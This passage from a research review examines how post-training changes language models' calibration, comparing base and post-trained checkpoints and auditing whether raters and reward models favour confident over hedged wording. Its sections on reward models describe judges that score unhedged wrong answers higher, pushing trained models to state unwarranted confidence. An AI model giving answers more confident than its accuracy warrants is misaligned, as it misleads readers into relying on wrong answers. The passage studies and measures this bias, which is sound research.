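Newer versions were no better at this task. Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1, although its training data extended about five months later and could have included some of the outcomes. On the *Confidence Bench* questions, the same upgrade nearly halved the Brier score. The topic mattered more than the version. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, though the geopolitics figure comes from only 34 questions.

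*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) finds that when forecasts differ sharply from the market price, most bets based on them lose, but returns can remain positive because the rare wins pay so much. The high loss rate alone doesn't show overconfidence. If a contract costs 10 cents and a perfectly calibrated model gives the event a 40% chance, such bets would lose 60% of the time and still be very profitable.

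### What differences between developers imply about post-training

All the 2026 models in these tests have been through post-training, and Opus 4.6 is underconfident, so post-training does not always make a model overconfident. Preference training might still push confidence upward in every model, while some developers offset it with other training. A well-calibrated final model could have had no such push, or a push of 15 points followed by an equal correction.

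Overconfidence in a final model could likewise have several causes. Developers use different training text, example answers, reward models and instructions, and they publish little about most of them. Any of these could explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on Sánchez's questions.

Comparing a developer's old and new models doesn't show which training change lowered their confidence. On the author-matching task, OpenAI's overconfidence fell from 60 points with GPT-4o to 1 point with GPT-5.6 Sol. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* suggests that OpenAI may have deliberately trained the newer model to be better calibrated and to decline more often. GPT-5.6 Sol did refuse to guess in 15 sessions, while GPT-4o never refused. But 38 points of the improvement came from higher accuracy and only about 22 from lower confidence. The base model and every later stage of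 training also changed in the two years between the models, and the models' final answers can't separate the effects of those changes.

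## Comparing a model before and after post-training

Many developers of open models release the base model alongside the post-trained one, so outside researchers can ask both the same questions. Any difference in calibration must come from post-training or from how the researchers tested the two models.

### Early comparisons

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that base models could be well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, where a single token gives the answer. They also introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to the token "True" when it is shown a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is true.

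OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contained two calibration plots, one for the base model and one for the model after RLHF. These plots show accuracy at each level of confidence, so a calibrated model lies on the diagonal. The base model was close to the diagonal, and the post-trained model was clearly farther from it. The plots covered only token probabilities and could not show which part of post-training was responsible.

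*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that the stated confidence of RLHF models is often better calibrated than their token probabilities. Post-training might therefore damage the token probabilities while leaving usable information in the stated confidence.

### Why text prediction should produce calibration

As the first section explained, Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training on text prediction should remove any easily corrected gap between confidence and accuracy. A calculation shows why. In their example, a model gives its top answer a probability of $c = 0.7$, counting all wordings together, but the answer is right only a share $a = 0.6$ of the time. Now multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by $e^{\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a small number, and rescale so that all the probabilities add up to 1 again. The average loss changes by

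$$\Delta(\tau) = \ln(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}) - a\,\tau$$

The slope of this expression at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$. A slightly negative $\tau$ therefore lowers the loss when confidence exceeds accuracy, and a slightly positive one lowers it when confidence is below accuracy. Some adjustment of this kind helps unless the two are equal. In the example, the best choice is $\tau = -0.44$, which moves the confidence to 60% and lowers the loss by about 0.02.

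However, the model has to make this adjustment one token at a time. An answer that means "Paris" can begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The", so the model needs an estimate of its final answer before writing the first word. This is plausible for a question about a capital city, but much less so for a long math problem, where the model reaches its answer only by working through the steps. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that base models would be calibrated when they answered directly but might not be when they reasoned first.

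The theory also predicts that SFT could preserve calibration, because SFT uses the same loss as text prediction. RLHF, DPO and RLVR use other objectives, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after them, though it doesn't rule it out.

More than 650 evaluations tested these predictions on sampled confidence. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and came from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. They answered two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions in a few words, in a full sentence or after written reasoning, with 50 samples per question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without written reasoning, whatever their size and whether they used a few words or a sentence.

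Base models that reasoned first were underconfident on the math problems. On the easier set, their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the 50 samples was much lower than its accuracy. Post-trained models were often overconfident. When they reasoned first, they were overconfident on the harder math set but underconfident on the easier one.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism without an answer key. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own answers. Models whose add-ons predicted this more accurately were better calibrated.

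Another comparison used three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The first two were fairly well calibrated, and the DPO version was much worse. The last two models differ only in the DPO stage, so this is stronger evidence that DPO harms calibration than a comparison of a base model with a finished one would be. But the DPO stage introduced new data as well as a new objective, so the loss of calibration could come from a preference for confident answers in the data or from the way DPO widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers.

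### Separating the training from the chat format

A post-trained model normally receives its questions in a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, while a base model receives plain text. The usual comparison therefore changes both the training and the prompt format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two by testing six pairs of models under three conditions: the base model with a plain prompt, the post-trained model with the same plain prompt, and the post-trained model with its chat template. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and confidence was the probability the model assigned to the answer letter. The table gives the ECE, with accuracy in brackets.

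| Model | Base, plain prompt | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 (63%) | 0.12 (69%) | 0.17 (69%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 (74%) | 0.08 (79%) | 0.11 (79%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 (68%) | 0.24 (70%) | 0.24 (73%) |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 (81%) | 0.11 (82%) | 0.14 (83%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 (49%) | 0.38 (57%) | 0.42 (58%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 (73%) | 0.22 (74%) | 0.25 (74%) |
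| Average | 0.06 (68%) | 0.19 (72%) | 0.22 (73%) |

Post-training raised the ECE by 13 points on average, and the chat template added almost 3 more. Post-training alone increased it for all six models, from 2 points for the larger Llama model to 32 for the smaller Gemma model. Within each family, the increase was larger for the smaller model. Accuracy rose in every pair, so lower accuracy can't explain the higher ECE.

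Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe these scores as covering all four options for each question, but the highest scores are consistent only with a calculation on the option the model chose. A model that put 100% on one option for every question and was right 58% of the time would have an ECE of 0.42 on its chosen answers and 0.21 over all the options. Gemma 3 4B's final score is therefore about what it would get if it were completely certain of every answer.

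### The same models with other signals

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison using P(True), percentages, and a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Each model judged every option, including those it would not have chosen. The table shows the average ECE for the six models. The last two columns differ in which speaker's turn contained the proposed answer.

| Signal | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Chat template, assistant's turn | Chat template, user's turn |
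|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Confidence in words | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The base models' stated percentages were already badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.39. Only a quarter of the options were right, so a model that gave every option 64% would have had the same ECE. On the same options, the base models' P(True) had an ECE of only 0.10. Post-training made both measures worse, leaving P(True) badly calibrated too.

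A base model can state poorly calibrated confidence percentages without contradicting Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, which covers the distribution of the model's answers and not its statements about them. Training on text prediction rewards the model for giving percentages like those people write in similar passages, and these may not match the model's own accuracy.

The chat template had a less consistent effect than post-training. It lowered the error on P(True) for three of the six models, including both Qwen3 models, and raised it for the other three.

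Moving the answer from the user's turn to the assistant's had a larger effect. As the first section described, it raised stated percentages by 18 points. It also raised P(True) by 16 points and confidence in words by 27. The models gave some wrong answers almost no chance of being right in the user's turn but as much as a 60% chance in the assistant's.

The same effect appeared on math problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options, with average gaps of 8 to 17 points in the stated percentages. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 11 points on the original test. Part of the gap may come from wording, because the prompts asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. Both the turn and the wording present the answer as the model's own, so the experiment supports an effect of ownership but doesn't show how much each cue contributes.

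### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison uses the same questions and grading for both models, because a test's difficulty alone can determine whether a model looks overconfident. The prompt should also be the same, but the base model was trained on plain text and the post-trained model on a chat template. It is therefore best to test the post-trained model with both a plain prompt and its chat template, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did.

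The prompt matters more on some tests than on others. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted confident errors on 22,267 factual questions, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 95%. The Llama 3 8B base model made 18 such errors. The post-trained model made 637 with the chat template and 108 with the base model's prompt.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the model's weights, but their counts support this for at most one of the three models. Going back to the base model's prompt removed 85% of the increase for Llama 3 8B, 66% for Qwen3 8B and 49% for Mistral-7B. These shares are rough because the paper's tables give conflicting figures for how many confident errors the base models made, and conflicting results on whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy. The base model's prompt also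 included worked examples, which could have changed the confidence independently of the template.

Accuracy should match too, which can be done by keeping only the questions on which both models give the same answer. Suppose they agree on 700 of 1,000 questions and are right on 560 of those, or 80%. If the base model's average confidence on the 700 is 79% and the post-trained model's is 93%, the 14-point difference is purely a change in confidence. The drawback is that the models probably agree more often on easy questions.

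Another way to compare the models is to have both score the same text. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) took answers from three post-trained models and calculated the probability that the base version of each assigned to them, averaged over the tokens. The table compares the ECE of the base and post-trained models' probabilities on two sets of factual questions.

| Model that wrote the answers | TriviaQA, own probabilities | TriviaQA, base model's | Natural Questions, own probabilities | Natural Questions, base model's |
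|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

The answers in each comparison are identical, so accuracy can't explain the differences. The base models did far better on both tests, but their errors on Natural Questions were still large, so we can't assume that base models are calibrated on every kind of question. This method measures a base model's confidence in another model's answers. The base model gives a low probability to answers that differ from its own, which may make it appear less confident than it would be in its own answers.

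Finally, the two models should differ by only one stage of training. Often the "before" model has already had some post-training. For example, the comparison of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in *Know When You're Wrong* started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. Release names can also be misleading. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the SFT stage of Olmo 3 Instruct started from the SFT version of the reasoning model, not from the base model. Comparing the base model with Instruct-SFT therefore measures the combined effect of two rounds of SFT.

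### Stage by stage in OLMo 2

OLMo 2, an earlier set of models from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with a checkpoint for each stage of post-training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes these stages as SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Tan and colleagues used TriviaQA to measure three signals at each stage of the 7-billion-parameter model. The third signal, semantic entropy, measures how much repeated samples differ in meaning, and they rescaled it to run from 0 to 1.

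| ECE of | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-probability confidence | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Stated confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

In OLMo 2, the calibration of token probabilities got worse at each post-training stage, while that of stated confidence improved. Stated confidence was much worse calibrated than token probabilities after SFT but slightly better calibrated by the end, partly because the token probabilities had deteriorated. Tian and colleagues also found that stated confidence was better calibrated in RLHF models.

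The error in OLMo 2's stated confidence fell by 7 points during DPO. It should have grown if raters had taught the model to state too much confidence, so the drop counts against biased rewards as the main cause of the model's stated overconfidence, at least on trivia. The evidence is limited because Tan and colleagues don't give the accuracy at each stage, and a 7-point rise in accuracy with no change in stated confidence would have produced the same drop. The preference data were also largely synthetic, so any human preference for confident answers could have reached the model only indirectly.

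Tan and colleagues plot the base model's calibration on its own answers but do not give the ECE. The plot shows that SFT had already made token-probability confidence less well calibrated. The base model's ECE on the final model's answers was 0.027. If its ECE on its own answers was similar, SFT accounted for nearly three quarters of the total increase in ECE.

### Stage by stage in Tülu 3 and Zephyr

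Tülu 3 8B went through the same three stages, starting from Llama 3.1 8B. Huang and colleagues tested each checkpoint on their factual questions. The answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so changes in length can't have distorted the probabilities much. The table's last column is calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers.

| Stage | Answers with at least 95% confidence | Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence | Share of these confident answers that were wrong |
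|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 7% | 63 | 4% |
| SFT | 14% | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 24% | 621 | 12% |
| RLVR | 28% | 852 | 13% |

The number of confident errors grew almost fourteenfold, partly because the finished model gave about four times as many confident answers as the base model. Many of the additional answers were right, so the share of confident answers that were wrong is a better measure of the loss of calibration. That share rose about threefold. A calibrated model should be wrong on at most 5% of answers in this range. The base model meets that limit, and all three later versions exceed it.

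SFT raised the share of confident answers that were wrong at least as much as DPO did, and RLVR raised it the least, although Huang and colleagues emphasize the effect of DPO and RLVR. First-token entropy, which is lower when a model concentrates its probability on fewer options, fell most during SFT (from 3.6 to 2.8) and least during RLVR (from 2.2 to 1.9).

Answer length can distort such a comparison, as it did for Zephyr, a model built on Mistral-7B. Its confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. But the SFT version answered in whole sentences, and ordinary words such as "the" or "official" often have plausible alternatives, so their lower probabilities pulled most answers below the 95% threshold. With the threshold at 80%, the SFT version made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). The fiftyfold increase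 after DPO is therefore a poor measure of how much that stage changed the model's confidence in the facts.

### Why results for SFT disagree

Nakkiran and colleagues' SFT model stayed fairly well calibrated, while SFT harmed the calibration of OLMo 2's and Tülu 3's token probabilities. The theory suggests one reason is the training data, because training with the text-prediction loss should calibrate a model on the kind of data it trains on. If the examples resemble the test questions, SFT can teach the model how often its answers are right. If they are general conversations written by stronger models, the model learns to imitate confident answers to questions it may not be able to answer itself, so its confidence on a trivia test need not match its accuracy.

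That can't be the whole explanation, because Zephyr's SFT data were also general conversations. The confidence signal probably matters too. Nakkiran and colleagues grouped answers by meaning, while the OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 results depend on the probabilities of particular tokens. SFT teaches a model a fixed style as well as facts, and a model that consistently phrases an answer one way will give the tokens in that phrasing higher probabilities, even if it is no more certain of the content.

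### Cases where post-training helped

Stated confidence improved in OLMo 2, and reinforcement learning can improve other confidence signals too. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that samples several reasoned answers to a question and prefers those with a larger gap between the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Training on these preferences improved calibration on math and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy, and the gains were largest for models that had been poorly calibrated.

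Post-training can also improve discrimination at one point in an answer and harm it at another. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same math problems. They trained one with SFT on a stronger model's correct solutions, one with reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers, and one with distillation, in which the stronger model supplied target probabilities for the smaller model's own attempts. They measured confidence by how strongly the model concentrated its probability on a few possible next tokens.

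Before reasoning, the original model's confidence separated problems it could solve from those it couldn't with an average AUROC of 0.59. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 0.32, so the model tended to be more confident on problems it would fail. After reasoning, however, the RL-trained model's confidence was more useful than that of the SFT and distilled models. Voting among only the most confident tenth of its solutions gave 62.8% accuracy, compared with 57.4% when voting among all of them. The same filter lowered accuracy by about 5 points for the SFT and distilled models.

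The low figure before reasoning may partly reflect how the researchers measured it. They used the distribution of the first token, and a model trained to open every solution the same way would give that token a high probability whatever the problem.

The effect of post-training also depends on the kind of judgment. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on two tasks. Post-training made the models worse on average at telling whether a person or an AI had written a German text. In the two models with a checkpoint for each stage, this decline occurred during SFT. But on true and false statements containing negations, post-training improved the answers of several base models that had done poorly.

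Laubrock measured how well the answers separated the two classes, not calibration, but one result directly concerns confidence. Laubrock told the models what share of the texts came from an AI, which should shift the log-odds of each answer by a known amount. Base models shifted them too little, and most post-trained models shifted them too much.

### What a combined gap leaves open

When a finished model has been through several kinds of training, comparing it with its base model shows only their combined effect, and opposite changes can cancel out. Comparing checkpoints from each stage separates these changes, but each measured effect still depends on the stages before it. A model whose confidence already averages 92% after SFT can rise by at most 8 points during DPO, so most of the increase tends to be attributed to the first stage that raises confidence. The small increase that Huang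 and colleagues found at Tülu 3's RLVR stage doesn't show that RLVR would have had a small effect on the base model.

A post-training stage also changes several things at once. Moving from SFT to DPO introduces new prompts, new answers, a judge's preferences and a different objective. Even a clean difference in calibration between the SFT and DPO models is therefore consistent with both biased rewards and sharpening. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to vary one factor while keeping the others fixed.

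The Olmo 3 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model allow part of this comparison. They come in separate versions for math, code, instruction following and a general mix. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* also runs the reasoning models with their reasoning section left empty, which separates the effect of the trained weights from the effect of writing out the reasoning. That study examines how varied the models' answers are, but the same comparisons would work for calibration.

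## Testing whether raters and reward models pay for confidence

Comparing checkpoints can't distinguish biased rewards from sharpening, but researchers can test raters and reward models directly. If neither gives answers higher scores for confident wording, biased rewards can't have taught a model to sound confident.

### The fixed-answer audit

In this test, a researcher words one answer in several ways, such as "The treaty dates from 1887", "I'm not sure, but I think the treaty dates from 1887" and "The treaty certainly dates from 1887". Raters then choose between the versions, or a reward model scores each one. The date is the same in every version, so any consistent preference must come from the wording. The researcher repeats the test with a wrong date and reports the results for right and wrong answers separately.

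Pooling results for right and wrong answers can hide a bias toward confidence. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. One judge prefers the unhedged version of every right answer and the hedged version of every wrong one. Another ignores correctness and picks the unhedged version 80% of the time. Both pick the unhedged version 80 times, but only the second would teach a model to sound sure when it is wrong.

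*One Bias After Another* sets out the ranking that a sound reward model should produce on questions it can answer. With $r$ for the score, C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for added uncertainty, the ranking is

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

A correct answer without a needless warning should rank highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a wrong answer with no hedge. Correctness matters more than wording in this ranking, but a needless warning makes a correct answer less useful, and a warning reduces the harm a wrong answer does.

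Some developers write a similar ranking into their instructions for language-model judges. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a five-point honesty scale that scores an entirely wrong answer 1 if it is confident and 2 if it is not. On a similar scale in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), an answer with minor errors can still score well if it says precisely where it might be mistaken. These scales help only if the judge can tell which answers are wrong.

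### How raters respond to tone

People miss more factual errors in text that sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to write either assertively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers who couldn't see these instructions to mark errors. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive text and smaller for cautious text. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers found more.

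The instructions also changed what the answers said, so this was not a fixed-answer audit. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model gave a recipe in its assertive answer, but in its cautious answer it said it didn't know and described ordinary gin. The researchers' own error counts correct for such differences in judgments of accuracy, but not in judgments of overall quality. Ratings of assertiveness and quality, made by separate groups, had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the causal direction is unclear, since good answers may sound more assertive.

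Preference data show a bias against hedging but none in favor of emphasis. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four sets of paired answers for hedges and for emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also slightly preferred plain answers to emphatic ones. These differences are small. Paired answers also differ in content, so the hedged answers may have been worse.

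*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how much hedges affect people's trust in a partner's work. Its 210 participants read records of a puzzle game in which one partner gives instructions and the other places the pieces. They then judged the latest move. When the partner's message was generic, people accepted 78% of wrong moves. They accepted 57% when the message described the move, 36% when it was hedged, and 30% when they could see the board. Hedged messages also helped people tell right moves from wrong ones about as well as seeing the board did. The benefit was less clear when the model's own uncertainty determined which messages carried a hedge.

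Hedges may influence raters less when they can check the answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that human judges based their verdicts on correctness, not on hedges or emphasis. Its question-answering task includes a reference answer, which raters of ordinary chatbot conversations usually don't have.

### A penalty on doubt or a bonus for emphasis

Penalizing doubt and rewarding emphasis both make a model sound surer, but they change its wording differently. Suppose a model words 60% of its answers plainly, hedges 30% and makes 10% emphatic. The table applies the formula for the model that maximizes the RLHF objective, with β at 0.5, so one extra point of score multiplies the odds of a wording by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

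| | Plain | Hedged | Emphatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After a one-point penalty on hedges | 81% | 5% | 14% |
| After a one-point bonus for emphasis | 37% | 18% | 45% |

A penalty on hedged answers and a bonus for emphatic ones both reduce hedging, so counting hedges is not enough to identify the cause. The penalty leaves the ratio of plain to emphatic answers at six to one, and the bonus leaves the ratio of plain to hedged answers at two to one. An audit needs hedged, plain and emphatic versions to detect the difference.

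The two problems also need different fixes. If raters penalize doubt, the developer can train the reward model on pairs in which the hedged version of a wrong answer ranks above the plain one. Discouraging words like "certainly" would do little, because most of the overconfident answers are plain. If raters reward emphasis, the developer needs pairs in which the plain version of a wrong answer ranks above the emphatic one. In that case, encouraging hedges in general would add doubt to answers that don't need it and leave the reward for emphasis in place.

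Most of the evidence points to a penalty for expressing doubt. Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant on questions about capital cities. They paired the questions with the openings of answers, such as "I think it's", and left out the city. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

Zhou and colleagues also found that a GPT-3 model with RLHF used more emphatic phrases than hedges, while the base and SFT versions did the opposite. A penalty on expressing doubt could explain this without any bonus for emphasis. Forty of their 49 prompts asked the model to express its certainty, which discouraged plain answers, and a model penalized for doubt would then choose emphasis over hedging. However, OpenAI's reward model might have scored the phrases differently.

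Language-model judges show the same order of preference. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* added hedges or emphatic phrases to answers and asked judges whether each answer was correct. The table gives the share of 844 right and 156 wrong GPT-4 answers that two judges accepted as correct.

| Judge | Answers | Emphatic | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Right | 90% | 95% | 48% |
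| Llama 3 8B | Wrong | 38% | 53% | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B | Right | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | Wrong | 26% | 32% | 24% |

The smaller judge accepted correct answers 47 points less often when they were hedged, and wrong answers 40 points less often. The larger judge penalized hedging much less. Neither judge rewarded emphasis. Such judges increasingly replace human raters, so their penalty for hedging can affect training even when people wouldn't penalize it.

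### How readers interpret unhedged answers

Readers treat plain statements as confident, so a model can mislead people without using emphatic phrases. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard trivia questions with the opening of a model's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time whether the opening was plain or emphatic, but looked it up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged.

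Overconfident wording also did more lasting damage than needless hedging. In a 50-round game, new participants learned after each round whether the model had been right. Those who saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 rounds scored an average of 86% in later rounds with calibrated wording. Those who saw five hedged right answers instead averaged 98%.

How much readers rely on emphatic wording varies by language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, both in that language and in English. Participants relied on emphatic openings 55% of the time in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese.

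People also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o hedged most of its Japanese answers, but this didn't remove the risk of overreliance. Rathi and colleagues estimated that the chance of an emphatic answer from GPT-4o being wrong and the reader relying on it anyway was about 12% in Japanese and 7% in English. An audit of English-speaking raters may therefore not apply to raters who work in other languages.

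### Reward models and stated confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* ran the audit with numerical confidence scores instead of words. It took about 3,000 pairs from the RewardBench test, each with a better and a worse answer, and added random confidence scores that were either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) on a ten-point scale. The first two columns of results show how often a model preferred the high-confidence version of the same answer. The last two show how often it preferred the better answer, first without confidence scores and then with a low score on the better answer and a high score on the worse one.

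| Model | High confidence preferred, better answers | High confidence preferred, worse answers | Better answer wins, no scores | Better answer wins, scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 97% | 87% | 92% | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 97% | 94% | 83% | 48% |
| Tülu 2 7B, after DPO | 60% | 59% | 75% | 64% |

Both reward models gave higher scores to high confidence, even on the worse answers. Reversing the confidence scores made ArmoRM choose the worse answer in most pairs. The DPO model, scored by its changes in probability, had a much weaker preference for high confidence, but it too barely distinguished between better and worse answers.

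The results don't show whether the models penalized low confidence or rewarded high confidence, because no test compared an answer with a confidence score to the same answer without one. The preferred answers in RewardBench are also not always the more accurate ones, because the benchmark covers conversation and safety as well as reasoning.

### Reward models and hedged answers

*One Bias After Another* used answers known to be right or wrong and compared the scores that five reward models gave to "The answer is ..." and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..." on four sets of questions. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, wrong answers usually scored higher when stated plainly than when hedged. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers, where the hedged version scored higher 63% of the time.

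The next table gives the results for MMLU. The first three columns of results show how often the plain version beat the hedged version of the same answer. Results for right answers are split by whether the reward model ranked the right answer highest. The last column compares a hedged right answer with a plain wrong one.

| Reward model | Right answer, model ranks it highest | Right answer, model does not | Wrong answer | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong one |
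|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 64.1% | 48.6% | 62.4% | 46.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 99.5% | 95.4% | 97.1% | 30.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 99.8% | 98.7% | 93.9% | 55.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 95.8% | 82.3% | 71.7% | 56.8% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 99.7% | 98.6% | 97.6% | 46.3% |

The three Skywork models scored the plain version higher almost every time, whether or not the answer was right. AllenAI-Llama-8B's scores depended more on correctness, but it still scored the plain version of most wrong answers higher. Across the five models and four question sets, the right answer beat a wrong one less often when it was hedged, with an average drop of 22.6 percentage points.

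Some of this penalty may apply to any added phrase. *One Bias After Another* did not test emphatic openings, but Zhou and colleagues did, using the same OpenAssistant DeBERTa reward model. An emphatic opening lowered the score by 3.2 points compared with a plain one, more than half of the 5.9-point drop from a hedge.

The researchers reduced the penalty for hedging without retraining the reward models. They averaged each model's internal activations for hedged answers and for plain ones, subtracted one average from the other, and removed the resulting direction from the activations before the model computed its score. On average, hedging a right answer no longer lowered its score, and accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

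The adjusted models' preferences also depended more on whether they got the question right. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B now preferred the plain version of a right answer 65% of the time on questions it got right and 34% of the time on those it got wrong. The model therefore already had information about its own reliability, but the penalty on hedging had outweighed that information.

### From slight biases in the data to strong ones

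A reward model can turn a weak pattern in its training data into a strong preference. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers with more of one feature, changing as little else as possible, and compared reward models' choices with the majority view of three people.

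On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's. Some of these preferences had a visible source in the training data. For example, when only one answer in a pair used jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models favored jargon far more strongly than the people in the experiment did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test hedging, but the OpenAssistant reward model seems to fit the same pattern. In its training data, raters chose hedged answers only 9% less often than plain ones. When *One Bias After Another* tested the model on complete but wrong answers, the model scored the plain version higher 61% to 73% of the time, depending on the question set. The comparison is rough because the training pairs also differed in content.

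If reward models amplify small biases, better instructions for raters may not be enough. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the losing answer had more of the unwanted feature. The reward model's disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, although it rose slightly for list formatting and agreement with the user. A developer using this method for hedging couldn't make the unhedged answer lose every time, because the better wording depends on whether the answer is right.

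### Could the preference be justified?

Raters who can't check the facts may have a good reason to prefer unhedged answers, because hedged answers are more often wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%. This difference might explain the pattern in Zhou and colleagues' preference data.

Plain wording can also be the better choice overall when most answers are right. Suppose it adds one point of value to a right answer but subtracts three from a wrong one, because the reader gets no warning. If more than 75% of answers are right, a judge who can't tell right answers from wrong ones should prefer plain wording for all of them, including the wrong ones.

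This defense applies only to a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so splitting the results by correctness tests it. Skywork-Llama-8B can tell them apart to some extent, scoring a plain right answer above a plain wrong one about 73% of the time across the four question sets. Yet on MMLU it preferred the plain version of nearly every wrong answer.

A reward model might still treat a hedge as evidence of error, since it scores each version separately, without information that the answer is the same. The figures in *Wrong with Confidence* imply that a hedge lowers the odds of an answer being right by a factor of about 2.6. Evidence of that strength would lower a judge's rate of picking the right answer from 73% to roughly 50% when the right answer is hedged. Skywork-Llama-8B's rate fell to 46%, so its loss of accuracy is not much larger than the evidence could justify.

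But evidence that is useful for judging answers can be harmful as a reward. A hedge signals error only as long as models hedge when they are unsure. Rewarding answers without hedges trains a model to stop hedging, which makes its answers sound better without making them more likely to be right. Hedging is already a weak signal, since 75% of the wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* had no hedge.

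Developers sometimes penalize hedging on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, lowers the reward when a caption contains too many hedges, because a model could otherwise get a good score from its judge by hedging everything. A typical caption of 150 to 300 words can include one to three hedges without a penalty. The penalty depends on the number of hedges, not on whether the hedged claims are doubtful.

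### What a biased reward does to the trained model

A reward model that gives higher scores to confident answers may not make the language model sound more confident. The difference in score affects training only if the language model produces both confident and hedged answers. The penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits the change. *One Bias After Another* tested only reward models, not the language models trained with them.

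*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* trained language models using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. It compared ordinary PPO with three variants in which a quarter of single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score. One variant kept the original reward model, and the other two changed how confidence affected the reward.

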